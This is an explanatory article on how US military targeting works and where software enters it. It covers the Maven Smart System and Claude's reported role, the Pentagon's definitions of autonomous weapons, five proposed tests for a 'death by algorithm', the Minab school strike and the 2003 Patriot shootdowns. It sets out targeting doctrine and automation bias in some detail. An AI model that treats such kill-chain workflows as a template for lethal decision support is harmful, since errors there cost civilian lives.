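# Deaths by Algorithm in US Military and Government Use of AI: What Would Count, and Whether It Has Happened

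## How US strikes are decided and where software enters

The United States military uses software to search for possible targets, rank them, plan attacks on them and, in some defensive weapons, open fire. Civilian agencies use software to help decide who receives benefits or care. "Death by algorithm" is a loose name for a death that such a system brings about. People disagree about whether US government use of such software has already caused one, partly because it is unclear who decides what. A planned US strike is rarely one person's decision. Analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders each handle part of it, sometimes years apart, and software may have shaped any part. Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the whole sequence, from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result.

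### Hand-written rules and learned models

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to turn data into an output such as a label, a score or a command. Engineers can write it by hand as a list of conditions. A rule in an air-defence system might label an object hostile if it is closing on the ship above a certain speed and does not answer the signal that friendly aircraft answer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to guarantee a human role in lethal decisions, classes the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile-defence system as systems that use hand-written rules. Such rules can go badly wrong, and these weapons have had tragic accidents, but engineers can in principle work out afterwards which condition produced which output.

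In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, often with the right answers attached, instead of writing the conditions it follows. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match. The trained model tends to do well on data that resemble the examples, but it can fail on other data, and it may give a wrong answer with the same apparent confidence as a right one. The advocacy group gives the example of a model that has learned from overhead pictures of Houston and then has to interpret pictures of Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. After an error, investigators may have both the input and the output and still be unable to give a reason that a person would recognise.

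Computer vision is machine learning for images. A vision model receives a satellite photograph or a frame of drone video and outputs labels such as "truck" or "person", usually with a confidence score. It can also mark what has changed between two pictures of the same place, but it may mistake one object for another. A language model takes in text and generates an answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation. It can translate an intercepted message or condense a long report, but it may mistranslate a dialect or write a fluent sentence that has no basis in the document being summarised.

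### Targets chosen in advance

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual for operations involving several services, is the fullest public description of how American forces choose targets. It divides targeting by timing into deliberate targeting, for targets that planners already know about and can schedule, and dynamic targeting, for those that appear or become reachable during the current operation, usually within the current 24 hours. Under this doctrine, all but wholly unexpected targets should go through deliberate targeting.

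That route can start long before any war, with the database of possible targets that each regional command keeps for its part of the world. Analysts divide an adversary into systems (such as air defence or fuel supply), then into components, then into single sites. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, largely from unnamed sources, that the United States has compiled its target list over decades, that Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, maintains it, and that military lawyers scrutinise it.

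Software can widen the search for targets. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated scenario from Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, describes algorithms that scan satellite images for anything unusual. They flag twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The war is fictional and the army is unnamed, so the scenario illustrates what software can do but is not evidence of what US forces have done with it. Airwars says advanced militaries already use the technology.

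The next step is identification. Once analysts have picked out a site, they nominate it for development, which at this stage means only further study. They open an electronic folder for intelligence, planning and legal information, establish what the site is and what it does for the enemy, and select the points a weapon should hit. For an ordinary bomb or missile strike, a certified analyst measures those points in three dimensions. Translation software, object recognition and link analysis (mapping who calls or meets whom) can all contribute to the folder.

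Intelligence agencies may then vet the target, which means checking that it is what the folder describes. Vetting is optional, and the commander asks for it when the risk of a mistaken description is high or when a site might have both military and civilian uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that vetting every target would take the agencies' limited capacity away from the risky cases. The agencies' findings do not bind the commander. They are meant to make the uncertainty clear, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

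Next, a board or similar body validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when troops may use force). Military lawyers advise on this step. A target that passes goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if a condition applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Staff keep a separate no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. This list protects a school only if someone has recorded the building as a school, which is why old data matter in the case of the Iranian school that a US missile hit in February 2026.

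After targets are validated, the commanders of the air, land and sea components, along with national agencies and the joint staff, nominate targets to be struck in a particular period, often the next day's air operations. Staff merge the nominations into one prioritised list. The joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation, approves the list or delegates the approval. Meanwhile, planners match weapons to targets and estimate the damage to anything nearby. Software can rank targets and match weapons to them quickly, and the software US forces now use does both.

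Albergotti's sources describe human reviewers going over targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike to confirm that they are legitimate. If a reviewer notices something odd, common practice is to send the target for a computer-vision comparison of satellite images. In this account, a target that looks normal to the reviewer would not normally get that comparison.

The unit with the order then plans its mission and fires. Afterwards, staff judge whether the attack had the intended effect and whether the target needs another attack, a step the doctrine calls combat assessment. Software can compare images from before and after the attack and sort the damage reports. The results feed into the next round of target lists.

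### Targets found during an operation

For a dynamic target, the military uses a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Fixing a target means establishing its position. The "target" step covers the choice of weapon and the permission to use it. Some dynamic targets are already on a target list but were not selected for the current day. Others are unexpected, so the military has to identify and validate them on the spot.

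The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards here as in deliberate targeting, but accept that people will know less. A target counts as fully developed once the intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements for attacking it, even if its folder contains less than a scheduled target's would. Only the joint force commander, having accepted a higher risk, may validate a target or set of targets in the most urgent class, called "time-sensitive", such as a mobile missile launcher or a hunted leader who has just been located.

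According to Albergotti, the military has designed its AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites already in the database. This is one reporter's account, but it fits the time constraints of the work. Analysts have years to study a fixed barracks but only minutes for a moving truck, and nobody can watch every video feed in that time.

The Airwars scenario continues with a phone entering the area around the community centre and sending a text message. Software translates the message as containing the words "launching soon", and the human translator is away. A second program matches the phone to a thirty-year-old man and uses his social-media posts, calls and movements past cameras to score his likely membership of the opposing army. He gets seven out of ten, which is the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, reads only some of it and confirms.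 At each point a person could have stopped the process but had little to go on except another program's output. The scenario is meant to alarm, but it shows how errors can accumulate, because the score depends on the translation and the approval depends on the score. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

### What the Maven Smart System takes in and puts out

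A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces the idea to SAGE, a North American air defence system that went into service in the late 1950s (CNAS 2021). SAGE combined readings from radars around the edge of the continental United States into tracks of possible attackers. It showed operators which defences were in range, and the operators gave the order.

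Current arguments centre on the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to run computer vision over drone footage from the Middle East, because there was far more video than analysts could watch. Palantir, a data-software company, has since turned it into a platform for planning strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a fairly full account of the system, based mostly on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

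Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. Maven also identifies the friendly unit in the best position to attack a given target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Users can ask for lists of targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes, senior commanders) and have the system rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. A planner does much of this by clicking and dragging on a screen.

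The pace of the war suggests why commanders want Maven. According to a White House count that Klare cites, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the campaign that began on February 28, 2026, or over 340 a day. The count does not distinguish targets that Maven proposed from those that came from the old database and that Maven only scheduled.

Accounts also differ on how much the language model inside Maven does. Palantir's system has worked with Anthropic's model Claude since late 2024. Klare says the two together generate and rank target lists. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents whose contents then feed into Maven, and thinks language models are a long way from making targeting decisions. Both could be right if Maven's own database functions produce the lists and the language model processes the related documents.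 The evidence is thin either way, because Stanley was speaking at Palantir's own conference and Albergotti's sources are largely anonymous. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited OpenAI and other companies in its place, so the division of labour may have changed.

### Autonomous weapons, and where the operator stands

Maven makes recommendations to the people who order strikes, while an autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". US forces use this definition from the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which also sets duties for those who build and use such weapons. Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack. The wording has barely changed since 2012, though Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon had dropped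 the word "human" before "operator". Other countries need not accept the definition, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on one. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but no new text seems to have been published by early October.

The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous only if an operator selects the target or the specific group of targets. The weapon may still track the target, choose when to fire and steer itself to the point of impact. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but tanks in general, or all tanks of a certain model, do not.

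The Department of Defense also excludes systems that are not weapons from the directive. On a plain reading, the directive therefore does not cover a decision-support system such as Maven, however much the system contributes to a death. Some analysts consider this out of date. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, proposes treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and rewriting the definition accordingly.

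Outside the Pentagon, people usually describe the operator's role as a place in a "loop" of decisions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, roughly equates the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category with having a person "in the loop", who must approve each attack before it happens. For example, the chief executive of the American company Anduril says its Altius drone can recognise and track a target by itself, but that the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort.

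A person "on the loop" supervises a weapon that selects targets and fires without human approval, but the person can stop it. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that Navy ships carry against incoming missiles, can operate this way because a missile may arrive before anyone could approve a shot. The Pentagon calls such weapons operator-supervised and counts them as autonomous because the weapon still selects the target, even if an operator can interrupt it.

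When a person is out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack after launch. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, could attack this way without modern AI. It could detect an enemy radar from its emissions, fly into it and destroy it.

These positions describe how a force uses a weapon as much as how engineers built it. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop. Just Security notes that it could plausibly count as autonomous by some technical measures, even though operators reportedly keep the decision to attack. A change of settings or orders can move the same weapon from one category to another. After a death, investigators need to know what mode the weapon was in, as well as its model name, to establish whether a person chose the target.

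## What would count as a death by algorithm

People use "death by algorithm" in several senses, and no official body has settled on one. *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) uses the phrase for killing by weapons that pick and attack people without further human intervention. Heyns had earlier reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings. Sune With, Morten Dige and colleagues (2024) gave the title *Death by Algorithm* to a conference panel on "the frontier of automated killing", which suggests a similar sense.

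Some people use a much broader definition. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) classes the Minab school strike as an AI incident because US forces reportedly used Claude in some capacity, "even if the final decision was made by humans". The OECD labels that reasoning as AI-generated, so it is hardly a considered position, but it shows how broad a definition can be. People who agree on every fact about a strike can therefore still disagree about whether to count it.

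Five tests cover most of what people could mean:

- Test 1, automatic fire: a rule-based weapon in an automatic mode fired, and someone died whom no person had chosen as a target.
- Test 2, machine-selected target: a weapon using machine learning chose what to attack and attacked it, and someone died.
- Test 3, machine-proposed target: software proposed or detected the target, a person approved the attack, and someone died.
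- Test 4, reliance on software: people trusted software to catch errors, dropped or weakened a check, and someone died as a result.
- Test 5, administrative decision: an agency's algorithm denied, cut or misdirected something a person needed, and the person died as a result.

None of these tests depends on whether the victim was a civilian or whether the attack was lawful. An enemy soldier's death counts under Test 3 if he died because software correctly located his barracks, just as a child's death counts if it resulted from a labelling error. People who argue about whether a death by algorithm has happened usually mean deaths like the child's, so it helps to say which kind is at issue.

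### What speaks for and against each test

In the clear case that Test 1 describes, nobody chose the victim, and investigators may be able to tell from the weapon's records which mode it was in. The test also covers a supervised weapon whose operator could have stopped the shot but did not.

A problem with Test 1 is that it may cover landmines. A mine follows a fixed rule (explode if something heavy enough presses the plate), and nobody chooses who steps on it. The test excludes a simple mine only because the mine contains no computer and so runs no algorithm. But some naval mines contain processors that compare the sound of a passing ship with stored patterns, and it is hard to see why a processor should make so much difference to how people describe the death.

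Heyns distinguishes automatic systems, which respond to their surroundings predictably, from autonomous systems, which may sometimes respond unpredictably and are to that extent outside human control. On this view, a person who switches on an automatic weapon has already decided what should happen to anything that fits its rule. That seems right for a rule that can be stated in one sentence. It is less convincing for an air-defence system with many interacting conditions, whose operator may not know that a friendly aircraft meets its criteria for a missile that day. Test 1 is worth keeping for such cases, though we can learn little about modern AI from a death that meets it.

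Test 2 is closest to what Heyns had in mind. He observes that the user of an armed drone is physically absent from the attack, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon is also "psychologically" absent, because they do not decide on the spot whom to attack. The test also has a fairly clear boundary. If an operator picks out a truck and a drone then follows and hits it, the strike does not meet Test 2, however sophisticated the drone's vision model is.

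Critics would call that boundary too narrow. Lucy Suchman, a retired professor of anthropology, argues in Reason's *AI Warfare Is Boring but Deadly* (2024) that the image of the killer robot obscures how data-driven warfare and policing already threaten people. The same article describes staff officers and analysts who can mark people for death with less effort and thought, while someone else still pulls the trigger. If only Test 2 counted, a military could take every target from software for a year and record no deaths by algorithm, as long as someone pressed a button each time.

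Test 3 fills that gap. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a global trend of armed forces using AI to help choose targets and weapons and to judge the likely harm to civilians, and the test matches that trend. But it could cover most deaths in a campaign that commanders plan with such software, including those of enemy soldiers at correctly identified bases.

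The word "proposed" is also ambiguous. Software that finds a building nobody had listed has clearly proposed it. In other cases, people found the sites, and the software ranks thousands of them from an old database and recommends some to the officer who approves attacks for the first night. Test 3 as worded covers both cases. How much the death depended on the software differs between them, but that is a separate question.

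Under Test 4, a death can count even if the software made no mistake or did nothing at all, because a false belief about the software is enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites officials who described the Pentagon's Minab inquiry and said that some staff expected Maven to flag stale information. Palantir says that finding such deficiencies is not its responsibility. The practical reason to count such deaths is that institutions buy software partly so that people can stop doing certain work, and a definition that ignored the work they stopped doing would miss a predictable way for software to cause deaths. A sceptic could object, with some force, that this is an ordinary human failure, no different from trusting a colleague who never promised to check. Test 4 also demands more proof than the other tests, because someone has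 to show that people held the belief, that they dropped or weakened a check because of it, and that the full check would have prevented the death.

Test 5 applies to government decisions that don't involve weapons. Heyns reserves "death by algorithm" for weapons, but he notes that algorithms already influence government decisions on taxation and social benefits. A person who loses home care or medicine can die as a result, and the government is no less answerable because it acted through paperwork rather than a weapon. One objection to the test is that the death may come months after the decision, with illness, poverty and other people's choices also contributing. Another is that if a legislature sets an income limit and a computer applies it correctly, the legislature seems responsible for any resulting death. Test 5 is most useful where the program did something the law did not require,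 such as misreading a record or scoring a sick person as healthy.

### How much the death depended on the software

Each test describes what software did. Showing that the death depended on it is a further step, and that link can have one of three strengths.

The weakest is that the system was present, meaning that the people involved had it running during the operation. Presence is almost no evidence of cause, and sometimes nobody can establish even presence. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, when the Pentagon was pressed about civilian deaths in 2024 strikes in Iraq, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had played any part.

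A system contributed to a death if its output influenced the decision and made the death more likely. For example, it might have raised a site's priority, or produced so many proposals that an officer had less time to review each one.

A but-for cause is a factor without which the death would not have happened. This is the hardest link to prove, but some but-for links are trivial. The guidance computer in a cruise missile is a but-for cause of nearly every death the missile causes, because without it the missile would have landed somewhere else. Few people would call all of these "deaths by algorithm", because a person chose the destination. A but-for link therefore means little unless what the software did also meets one of the five tests.

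"Without the software" is also ambiguous. It could mean that staff did the same work by hand, or that the software did its job correctly. Suppose a program recommends a school as a target because its database lists the building as a barracks. Staff working by hand from the same database might have recommended the school too, only more slowly, so on that comparison the program may have made no difference. But if the comparison is with a program that checks every entry against recent images, the deaths depended on the lack of that check. Anyone who claims a but-for link should say which comparison they are making.

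The comparison with manual work is sometimes easier to make for a whole campaign than for a single strike. In the Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides*, the researcher Brianna Rosen says that AI removed the limits set by staff time in Gaza, which let the Israeli military target junior operatives it would not normally have attacked. If she is right, some people died who would otherwise have lived, though nobody may be able to name them. A similar claim about the United States would need evidence that American forces attacked kinds of targets they would otherwise have left alone.

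### When several things went wrong

A mistaken strike usually requires several failures. For example, an analyst might fail to update a record, a reviewer might not look at a new photograph, and a commander might approve the strike. If proper work at any step would have stopped the attack, each failure is a but-for cause of the resulting deaths, and a death can have any number of such causes. People who ask which one "really" caused the death are often asking whom to blame.

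The but-for test gives the wrong answer when each of two failures was enough by itself to cause the harm. The standard legal illustration is two fires that merge and burn down a house, where either alone would have destroyed it. Without either one, the house would still have burned, so the test implies that neither fire caused the loss.

Targeting can produce the same structure. Suppose a vision model labels a school as a barracks, an analyst with an old map independently makes the same mistake, and either error would have put the school on the target list. Lawyers and philosophers handle such cases by counting a factor as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. The model's label, the officer's approval and the launch form one such set, which would not have been sufficient without the label. The analyst's error belongs to another. Both errors therefore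 contributed to the deaths, though neither was a but-for cause, and neither error excuses the people responsible for the other. If nobody had read the model's label before the analyst's nomination went through, the label would not have contributed to the deaths.

Dropped checks are harder to assess, because nobody can observe what a missing check would have found. For example, suppose three reviewers work independently and each misses one bad target in five. All three will miss one in 125. If staff drop the third review, one in 25 gets through, five times as many. When a bad target gets past the two remaining reviewers, there is an 80% chance that the third would have caught it.

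That calculation assumes the reviewers are independent. If all three read the same out-of-date record, the third would very probably have missed the error too, and the 80% could fall to nearly zero. The Minab accounts leave a similar question open, because no civilian-protection team reviewed the site and the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about it.

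### Cause, fault and legal responsibility

Proving what caused a death does not settle whether anyone was at fault, meaning that they failed to do what they should have done, or whether anyone is legally responsible. If an operator follows every rule and a well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, the weapon could cause a death without anyone being at fault.

Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) argues that the United States clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, whether or not it used AI, because outsiders quickly confirmed that the building had been a school for years. If that is correct, the fault is clear even though the part software played is still unknown.

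Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, explains that failing to take precautions breaks the law of war but is not in itself a war crime. A war crime of this kind requires an attack wilfully directed at civilians or launched indiscriminately, although a gross failure to verify a target can serve as evidence of the necessary intent or recklessness. Bo also considers the possibility that planners gave a targeting platform outdated data. She says such platforms can flag the age of data, so failing to set up that function properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. The software would then be one of the causes, but the fault would lie entirely with people.

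Software makes less difference to a state's responsibility than to a person's. A book review in Inside Story suggests that attributing a program's output to the state that used it is probably no different from attributing a soldier's conduct to the state that gave the orders. Holding an individual accountable is harder, because a prosecutor has to show what that person knew and chose. So whether a death counts as a death by algorithm does not determine whether anyone committed a crime.

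### Four grades of proof

Evidence about the part software played in a death comes in four grades. The strongest is an official finding, a conclusion published by a body that could examine the records, such as a court or a military board of inquiry. These bodies make mistakes, and a military investigating itself has a stake in the outcome, but others can check a published finding against the reasons given for it. No such finding exists for Minab. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the inquiry's report until after the elections at the earliest.

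The next grade of evidence is a named source who was in a position to know, or an authentic document about the event. Unnamed officials rank below both. They may be telling the truth, and a careful reporter will have compared several accounts, but readers cannot judge the officials' access or motives. The Los Angeles Times account of the Minab inquiry belongs in this lower grade, even though its main sources were directly involved in the investigation.

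The weakest grade is inference from general facts to a particular case. For example, Central Command used Maven throughout the Iran campaign, so it probably used Maven in a given strike. Such an inference can be sound, but it gives no direct evidence of what happened in that strike.

Naming the source does not by itself raise a claim above the lowest grade. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This is an inference from someone who knows how such operations usually work. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, has said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports. He is an excellent source for the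 command's policy, but his general statement is much weaker evidence of how closely anyone looked at one building.

Each claim about a death needs a separate grade for the strength of its evidence. For example, missile fragments may establish who fired the missile, while everything known about the software comes from one anonymous official.

### One invented strike in seven versions

In this invented example, an American missile hits a warehouse on the edge of a foreign town at night and kills six members of a family who were sleeping inside. Fighters had stored rockets there until a year earlier. Only the software's role changes from one version of the example to the next.

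In the simplest case, people find, check and choose the warehouse, and the software only draws their map. In another case, a launcher is in automatic mode, with a hand-written rule to fire at the launch point of any rocket its radar tracks. Someone sets off a large firework beside the warehouse, the radar track fits the rule, and the launcher fires.

In another version, an armed drone programmed to attack rocket launchers patrols the district. The family's lorry is parked against the wall with a ladder on its roof. The drone's vision model labels the lorry as a launcher, and the drone fires without human approval.

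In two versions, an officer approves a proposal. In the first, a model scanning satellite images flags the warehouse, which was not on anyone's list. In the second, the warehouse has been in a database since the fighters used it, and planning software ranks the entries and recommends the warehouse for the first night.

The software may also have no part in choosing the target. Suppose planners pick the warehouse by hand but skip the usual check of new images because they wrongly believe their software flags old records. Finally, suppose people carry out the whole strike to professional standards, but months earlier an American agency's program had misread the family's papers and rejected their application for evacuation.

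| What the software did | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew the map | No | No | No | No | No | Present |
| Fired under a fixed rule | Yes | No | No | No | No | But-for |
| Chose the lorry and fired | No | Yes | No | No | No | But-for |
| Found an unlisted building | No | No | Yes | No | No | But-for, unless people would have found it anyway |
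| Ranked a listed building | No | No | Yes | No | No | Contributed; but-for if planners would have left it out |
| Nothing, but planners trusted it to flag old records | No | No | No | Yes | No | But-for, if new images would have shown the family |
| Wrongly rejected the evacuation request | No | No | No | No | Yes | But-for, if the family would have left |

Someone who examined only the crater and the missile fragments could not tell most of these versions apart. The evidence that distinguishes them is in settings, logs and staff members' memories, and the military holds most of it. The evacuation case also shows that being a but-for cause can mean little. The rejected application is as much a but-for cause as the drone's mistake, yet most people would put the missile first when explaining why the family died.

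A real case can meet more than one test. The unnamed officials who described the Minab inquiry say that Maven recommended the school site as a target and that staff trusted Maven to detect outdated data. If both claims are true, the strike meets the test for a building ranked by software and the test for misplaced trust in software.

### Whether a person's final decision settles the matter

Some people think that if a person made the final decision, the person killed and the software did not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this view in June 2026, when an interviewer asked about the Minab strike. Manson and Chang, in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, report that he said Anthropic's principle is that "a human makes the final decision" and that he thought the military had obeyed it. Amnesty International USA quotes him as saying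 that "a human made that final call, not Claude".

This view has much in its favor. The officer who approves a strike has the authority to refuse it, and the software does not. The law of war places its duties on people and states. A rule that keeps the decision with a person also keeps someone accountable for it, whereas talk of killer algorithms can give a careless commander an excuse. Amodei added that military decision-makers make terrible mistakes even at the best of times, and an army can bomb the wrong building without AI being involved.

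But he also said that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that someone who does not know how the military used the model cannot know whether the principle was followed. That is slightly too strong, since a person could know that every strike needs an officer's approval without knowing what Claude did beforehand. But the objection does show that Amodei inferred his claim about Minab from the rules.

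The more serious reply is that a person did approve, but habitual use of these systems changes what approval involves, as Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*. Software produces more proposals, faster, and its smooth interface hides where the data came from. Automation bias then leads people to approve what they receive. The pauses that planners regard as inefficient also gave people a chance to have doubts. A wrong proposal is therefore likely to go through, and harm becomes a routine product of the work even though a person signs off every time.

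Woodcock and Dorsey also see a legal danger here. The law requires commanders to act reasonably and take feasible precautions. If very fast targeting becomes normal, lawyers may come to judge what is "reasonable" and "feasible" by that pace, and excuse mistakes that would have been inexcusable for a slower staff.

Others make the point about speed more bluntly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Manson and Chang that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp". A book review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) cites a case in which Israeli officers had 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male.

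The reply depends on how people behave under certain conditions, so it needs evidence of that behavior, some of which comes from experiments on approval. Its weakness is that a tired staff with a paper list and an impatient general would approve bad targets too. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence behind the Minab strike, but they claim that AI amplifies existing failures. To show that the software mattered in a particular case, one would have to separate its effect from the effect of the order to hit so many targets so quickly.

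The final-decision view settles Tests 1 and 2, because if a person really chose the target, no machine selected it. It cannot settle Test 3, which assumes that a person approved, or Test 4, where people make every decision, including the decision to skip a check. A human approval can be a but-for cause of a death without being the only one. Courts sometimes hold that a later free choice breaks the link between an earlier act and the harm, but that reasoning is weak when the person making the later choice relied on false information from the earlier step. For example, an officer who approves an attack on a barracks has not decided to attack a school, even if the missile hits one.

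How much weight an approval deserves depends on what information the officer had besides the software's output, and on whether there was time to use it. The refusal rate would also help, but a low rate is hard to interpret, because an officer who has approved a thousand proposals in a row may have received a thousand good ones or may have stopped checking them.

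## Accident investigations of automated defensive weapons

Investigators can sometimes establish, almost to the second, how much an officer knew before approving an attack and how long he had to decide. Their findings have been most precise for air-defence weapons, which have used hand-written rules to classify targets for decades. The US cases are an Iranian airliner that USS Vincennes destroyed in 1988, a naval gunnery accident in 1989, and two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot cases are the most important for Test 1, which a death meets if a weapon in an automatic mode killed someone whom nobody chose as a target.

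### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. The radar tracks an object, and a computer classifies it by its flight path and other features, including whether it answers an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the shot before the battery fires. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can abort the missile in flight.

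*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts the history of Patriot's automatic mode, partly from memory. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had by then spent more than 35 years around the system. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the firing logic came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is far more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. Crews used it anyway against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for people to work through each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no losses, and Hawley says the Army came home trusting the mode more than it should have.

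### The Tornado

Late on March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The missile killed both men on board, named in the ministry's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

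The computer applied its rule correctly, but the rule was too loose. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles on sale around the world, and a Tornado beginning its descent also met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had.

The board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not show, so the aircrew did not know that their aircraft was not answering IFF queries. The battery could check the encrypted IFF code, but it did not have the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, a term that refers to the lack of direct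 links to headquarters and not to the firing mode.

The board also concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. But a crew who believe a missile is about to hit their radar have a strong reason not to wait.

The Ministry of Defence does not state which mode the system was in, but it says that the crew launched the missile and had a decision to make, which fits semi-automatic fire. Hawley implies that automatic mode was in general use at the time. The board's description of a human decision deserves more weight because the board had witness statements from both countries. If the board is right, the Tornado case fails Test 1 and meets Test 3, because software proposed the target and people approved the attack.

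*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's faulty transponder and found that the battery's crew had followed the rules. British investigators agreed that the transponder fault was a cause, but also blamed the battery's criteria, rules and training. Both accounts can be true, since a working transponder would have prevented the shot and tighter criteria probably would have as well.

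The RAF board made 12 recommendations. Those in the public summary mostly concern the British side and include research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry added an IFF check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. For Patriot, the board could only send its report to the American boards and ask British liaison officers to follow up.

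### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before a battery fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2 the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. This type of interceptor turns on its own seeker near the expected target. The seeker found a Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, aged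 30.

On this account, the shootdown of White's aircraft meets Test 1 about as clearly as any case could. Nobody had chosen his aircraft as a target, and the last human act before the launch was an order that was not meant to cause one. The track in his case corresponded to no real object, whereas the people who shot down the Tornado had selected its track but misidentified the aircraft.

Central Command's findings suggest instead that the command centre staff intended to launch an interceptor. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a passage from the findings in which two batteries reported an incoming missile and the staff "had to quickly launch" an interceptor, so they ordered a battery to launch status. If they did intend a launch, then people approved an attack on a target that software had proposed, which moves the case towards Test 3, although nobody chose White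 as the target.

Hawley is probably right about the automatic mode. He led the Army's study of the human factors in both shootdowns, and the mode he describes would explain why an order about launcher status was enough to launch missiles. But he was not in the command post and was writing nearly 14 years later. What the director meant is less certain, and Hawley gives no figure for how long the director had. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* describes an operator firing the missiles, which leaves out the distinction Test 1 depends on.

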